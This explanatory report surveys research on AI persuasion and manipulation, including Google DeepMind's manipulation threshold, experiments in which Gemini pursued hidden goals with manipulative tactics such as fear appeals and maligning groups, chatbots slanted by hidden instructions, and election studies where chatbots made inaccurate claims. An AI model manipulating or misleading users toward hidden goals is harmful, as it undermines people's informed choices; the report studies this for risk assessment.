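On September 22, 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its safety framework, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its own. A representative told the news site Axios that the company had developed new tests with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

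The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (3.1, April 17, 2026) sets a threshold for models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" over the course of their interactions with people. A model reaches the threshold only if it can do this in high-stakes contexts that the company has identified and severe harm can reasonably be expected. Google DeepMind calls the threshold exploratory and gives no figures for "substantially" or "severe".

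An AI that beats experts in short conversations would not automatically reach this level. The models in the expert contests changed attitudes quite reliably, but a chat about the monarchy does not cause severe harm. A less skilled model might reach the threshold if it misled people about something dangerous. Because the threshold is defined by harm, it also does not cover beneficial persuasion, such as helping people eat better, an example from Google DeepMind's Dawn Bloxwich in the University of Birmingham article.

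Before releasing a model that reaches the threshold, the company has to develop safeguards and a safety case, which is a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The company also recommends protecting the model from theft by insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. It does not recommend stricter security, because it expects manipulation to cause harm more slowly than other threats and thinks society can defend itself. The experiments on disclosure give some support to the idea that society can defend itself, but only for warnings that did more than label the chatbot as AI.

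Version 3.1 also introduced lower thresholds that trigger an earlier response to risks such as weapons and a model's ability to evade oversight, but it has none for manipulation. Google DeepMind uses "alert thresholds" to warn that a model may be approaching one of its main levels, but it has not published a number for manipulation that outsiders could check.

In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of the research organization GovAI welcomes the earlier thresholds but criticizes the company's reliance on internal judgment. The framework does not specify when outside experts would take part or who could block a release. These gaps matter especially for manipulation, because people could disagree widely about whether a measured change in beliefs is "substantial".

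## From laboratory effects to influence on everyday users

Google DeepMind's threshold for manipulation depends on how much a model changes beliefs and behavior when the stakes are high. Akbulut and colleagues, who ran the experiments behind the company's published results for Gemini 3 Pro, therefore tested finance and health as well as public policy. Their nine studies had 10,101 participants, with 3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India.

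### Policies, funds and supplements

In the policy studies, participants rated proposals such as letting the police use live facial recognition in public. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary sum ($1,000 in the US) between a steady fund and a riskier one. In the health studies, they chose between two invented supplements, one more effective and the other with fewer side effects. Unlike most persuasion experiments, the finance and health studies measured a preference between two options.

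The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group chatted for at least five rounds with a model that had a hidden goal, such as moving money into the risky fund, and instructions to use manipulative tactics. Another group's model also had a hidden goal, but its instructions told it not to deceive anyone or invent facts. The control group read one-sided information cards. These percentages come from the counts in the paper:

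| Outcome | Cards | AI with a goal | AI with a goal and manipulative tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched sides on a policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Donated to a campaign group | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Switched to the other fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Invested part of a bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Switched to the other supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Gave up part of a bonus for a supplement trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

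The rows on switching include only people who initially leaned against the option the AI or the cards favored. They counted as switching if they crossed the midpoint of the scale, even if they only moved from 49 to 51. The percentages therefore can't be compared with average shifts in points.

Gemini was most effective in finance. Even without instructions to manipulate, it raised the share of people who switched by 27 percentage points compared with the cards. The researchers had invented the funds, so nobody had an opinion about them beforehand. A conversation may also have explained the choice better than the cards could.

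In health, the AI did better than the cards only when it had instructions to manipulate. But the health cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like focus group reviews. Participants also found the health chatbot repetitive and less helpful, which may be a side effect of the model's safety training. The result therefore doesn't show that people are harder to influence about their health.

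Indian participants differed significantly from American or British participants in 22 of 24 comparisons. They were more willing to act in the policy and health studies, but their existing beliefs strengthened less often. A British experiment on rail policy is therefore a poor guide to how an assistant might influence someone choosing a supplement in India.

Conversations changed people's actions less than their views. The differences in donations and supplement trials were small enough to be due to chance. The campaign groups were fictitious, and the petitions were anonymous. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) used real petitions, which participants signed with their names and email addresses. Across two studies with 14,779 British adults, conversations with AI had sizable effects on political behavior. AI can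 therefore influence real actions as well as survey answers, at least when someone instructs it to ask for those actions.

### Manipulative tactics and their success

To measure Gemini's propensity to manipulate, Akbulut and colleagues had another model check its replies in the policy studies for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency and blaming an out-group. The checker found at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies when Gemini had instructions to use them, and in 8.8% when it had only a goal. The instructions more than tripled the rate of manipulative replies, but the share of people who switched sides was only about three percentage points higher with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

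Participants were less likely to change their beliefs in Gemini's favor when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it maligned a group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are correlations, and Gemini may have appealed to guilt because a participant was already resisting.

The counts are also unreliable. On a small sample, agreement between experts' labels and the checking model's was only 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With such noisy labels, even a strong link between manipulation and success could look weak. The results show that counting these tactics is a poor way to predict a model's influence, but they don't show that manipulation is ineffective.

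Everyday assistants usually have no hidden goal, but none of the human participants talked with a model that lacked one. The researchers simulated such conversations, with another model playing the user and Gemini only helping it reach a decision. Gemini used manipulative tactics in 1.9% of its replies. The rate with real users may be lower, because when Gemini had a goal, it used these tactics in 22.3% of replies to simulated users but only 8.8% of replies to real ones. If the same ratio held without a goal, the rate with real users would be about 0.7%.

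### Slanted answers to neutral questions

An assistant can influence its users without any of these tactics. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) describes an experiment in which people read the kind of summary that popular chatbots write when asked a simple question about a historical event. The summaries changed readers' social and political opinions, although nobody had told the chatbots to persuade. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the shifts were subtle and occurred even when the information was accurate.

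A short summary of a strike has to leave out most of the facts. If it describes the workers' demands in detail but mentions the cost to their employers only briefly, readers may sympathize more with the strikers without having read anything false. Researchers counting manipulative tactics would find none in such a summary, so a low count does not rule out this kind of influence.

In other experiments, researchers deliberately gave the chatbot a slant. In a University of Washington study with 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats, they added hidden instructions to some participants' messages, such as an instruction to answer as a radical left Democrat. PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI can alter your political* reports that participants' views shifted after they asked these chatbots about obscure topics such as covenant marriage, which is harder to end than ordinary marriage. The chatbots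 often tried to persuade by reframing the topic, according to UW News' *With just a few messages, biased AI chatbots swayed people's political views* (2025).

*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested framing more directly. Its 336 participants decided whether to change US defense spending after talking with a neutral chatbot or one that framed the subject around particular values. Although the researchers controlled the content, people who talked with a value-framed chatbot changed their budget choices significantly compared with those who talked with the neutral one.

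The experiments with deliberately slanted chatbots show that a chatbot can influence people without openly arguing, but they do not show that ordinary assistants are slanted. The Yale study is better evidence on that point because it tested the kind of answer users normally get. Its small effects suggest that asking a single neutral question influences people much less than a conversation with a model told to persuade.

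An assistant's net influence also depends on what people would have read instead. Bailey and Torres (2025) note in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that chatbots are increasingly replacing search engines. If a search would have led the user to an equally slanted article, the assistant adds no influence on that user. It can still influence the population as a whole, because articles lean in different directions, while one assistant may give millions of users the same slant.

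### New choices and settled loyalties

Voters often have long-standing preferences between candidates, whereas participants in the finance studies had none between the invented funds. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots could change voters' preferences during the 2024 presidential election in the United States and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland.

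More than 2,000 Americans talked with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Bailey and Torres report that about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, the effects on opposition voters reached about 10 points. The researchers also found large effects on support for a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelics.

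The most likely explanation is that most Americans had firm opinions about Trump by late 2024, while few had thought much about psychedelics. Hackenburg and colleagues report that in the contests with expert persuaders, which mostly concerned policies, 48% of people who initially opposed a position supported it after talking with AI. But none of these experiments randomly assigned how strongly people felt beforehand. The countries also differ in their parties, candidates and campaigns, any of which could explain part of the gap.

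The share of voters who switch candidates depends on how close they were to undecided, so a shift of 3.9 points doesn't mean that 3.9% switched. In an invented example, Trump supporters' ratings are spread evenly from 0 (certain to prefer Trump) to 50 (undecided), and everyone moves 3.9 points toward Harris. Only the 7.8% of supporters (3.9 / 50) who started above 46.1 cross the midpoint. If most supporters start near 0, far fewer cross.

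The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, revealing a chatbot's aim and instructions cut its effect roughly in half, so an assistant that campaigned covertly might have moved voters further. Information seems to account for much of the effect here too. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated* reports that the effect fell by more than half when the researchers stopped the chatbots from using facts and evidence.

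In all three countries, chatbots that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those that supported left-wing candidates, despite instructions to be truthful. A model can therefore mislead users more about one side than the other without anyone intending it.

Assistants may also make people more certain of what they already think, but the evidence is mixed. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes an experiment with 1,968 people in which GPT-4 could weaken attitudes but not strengthen them. In the Google DeepMind policy studies, however, about 55% of people who started out neutral or on the AI's side moved at least halfway toward full agreement with it, compared with 47% of those who read cards. The two results may differ because the DeepMind studies used a newer model, or because they included people who started out neutral and so had no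 existing view to reinforce. The question matters because assistants that agree with their users can push opposing groups apart only if AI can strengthen attitudes.

### How often people have such conversations

Participants in the *Levers* experiments kept chatting well past the minimum required for payment, which suggests that people find these conversations interesting once they start. But they had already signed up for a paid study. In Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*, the researcher Ethan Porter cautions that it is hard to get people to engage with such chatbots at all outside experiments.

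Chen and colleagues found that chatbots cost less per persuaded voter than traditional campaigning. But Hedrih (2026) reports in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* that traditional methods currently work better at scale. A television advertisement can reach people who would never start a conversation about politics with a campaign's chatbot.

For an assistant, the number of contacts depends on how often a user raises a contested question and how often the answer leans to one side. None of the experiments described here measured either rate in ordinary use.

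A calculation with invented figures shows how much these rates matter. Suppose someone has 60 conversations with an assistant each month, 2% of them about contested questions, and the assistant pushes one side in a tenth of those. The number of contacts per month is

60 × 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.12

or about one every eight months. They would probably not all concern the same question, so repeated pushes on any single view would be rarer still. If requests for historical facts or financial advice also carry a slant, there would be many more contacts, though probably weaker ones.

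Developers could measure these rates from their own logs without publishing anyone's conversations. They could report what share of conversations involve contested questions, how often the same user returns to a question, and how long such exchanges last. To measure the slant, they could ask the model the same questions with the political sides swapped and compare the answers.

### What remains after one or two months

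One month after the first *Levers* experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again. They found that 36% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained from participants' first chat and 42% from their second. In the election experiments, about a third of the shift remained after several weeks.

Beliefs about conspiracy theories changed more durably. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand found a reduction that lasted at least two months. This may be because someone who learns that the main evidence for a theory is false has little reason to believe it again, while someone persuaded to support rent control will keep hearing good arguments against it.

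How long persuasion lasts probably also depends on what people do after the conversation. If an assistant persuades a user to try a fund, the user may read about it, buy it and defend the purchase to a friend, and each of these actions could strengthen the new preference. Someone who changes their mind about high-speed rail usually has nothing to do as a result. The one-month figures come mostly from opinions like the one about rail, so the effect of everyday advice could last longer. However, in the donation experiment with canvassers, an earlier gift did not lead to detectably larger gifts months later.

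### One conversation every month

Existing data allow a rough illustration of how influence could build up. Suppose an assistant has a persuasive conversation with a user about the same issue every month, always arguing in the same direction. Each conversation adds 12.9 percentage points, the AI's average effect in the expert contests, to whatever remains of the earlier shift. The total shift approaches a limit of 12.9 / (1 − *r*) percentage points, where *r* is the share of the shift that remains from one month to the next.

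If 40% of the effect is kept each month, as in the *Levers* follow-up, the limit is 12.9 / 0.6, or 21.5 points. The ten-month follow-up to the expert contests implies much slower fading, since 1.9 of the original 12.9 points, or 14.7%, remained. If the same share faded every month, *r*, the share kept each month, would be 0.147 to the power of 1/10, or about 0.826, and the limit would be about 74 points.

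| Number of monthly conversations | Shift with 40% kept (pp) | Shift with 82.6% kept (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.9 | 12.9 |
| 2 | 18.1 | 23.6 |
| 3 | 20.1 | 32.3 |
| 6 | 21.4 | 50.6 |
| 12 | 21.5 | 66.6 |
| Limit | 21.5 | 74.0 |

Neither limit is a forecast. Both assume that the effect fades at a constant rate, but the two follow-ups together suggest that most of the loss comes early. A curve that passes through both measurements drops to 40% of the initial effect in the first month, then loses about 10.5% of the remainder each month. This curve gives a limit of about 62 points, but it combines results from different models and issues.

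Small differences in how much of the effect remains at follow-up also change the limit greatly. The 95% interval for the remaining effect is 0.4 to 3.3 points. If the effect fades at a constant rate, the lower end implies a limit of about 44 points and the upper end implies about 101, which is more than the whole scale.

The most doubtful assumption is that the effects of separate conversations simply add up, because by the second conversation the user has already heard the best arguments. If each conversation adds only half as much as the one before and users keep 82.6% of the shift each month, the shift peaks at about 17 points after the third conversation and then falls. If they keep 40%, it never exceeds the 12.9 points from the first conversation. But repeated conversations might remind users of arguments they had begun to forget, so that later effects fade more slowly than the first.

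Less frequent contact also reduces the total. With the slower fading, the limit is about 16.5 points instead of 74 if conversations happen once every eight months, as in the earlier example. Even the lower figure assumes that every contact has the full effect of a 14-minute conversation with a model told to persuade. An everyday assistant that gives a slightly slanted answer to a factual question would have a much smaller effect each time.

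Researchers have not yet measured how the effects of repeated conversations combine. An experiment could randomly assign people to one, three or six monthly conversations on the same issue, with the last conversation on the same date for everyone. If the effects add up, the gap between the groups should equal what remains of the earlier conversations' effects, as predicted from the rate of fading in the one-conversation group. A smaller gap would mean that later conversations add less. Another survey three months later would show whether repetition also makes the effect last longer. To test ordinary use, another group could spend the same months getting help with everyday tasks from an assistant that never argues with them but whose factual answers lean slightly to one side.
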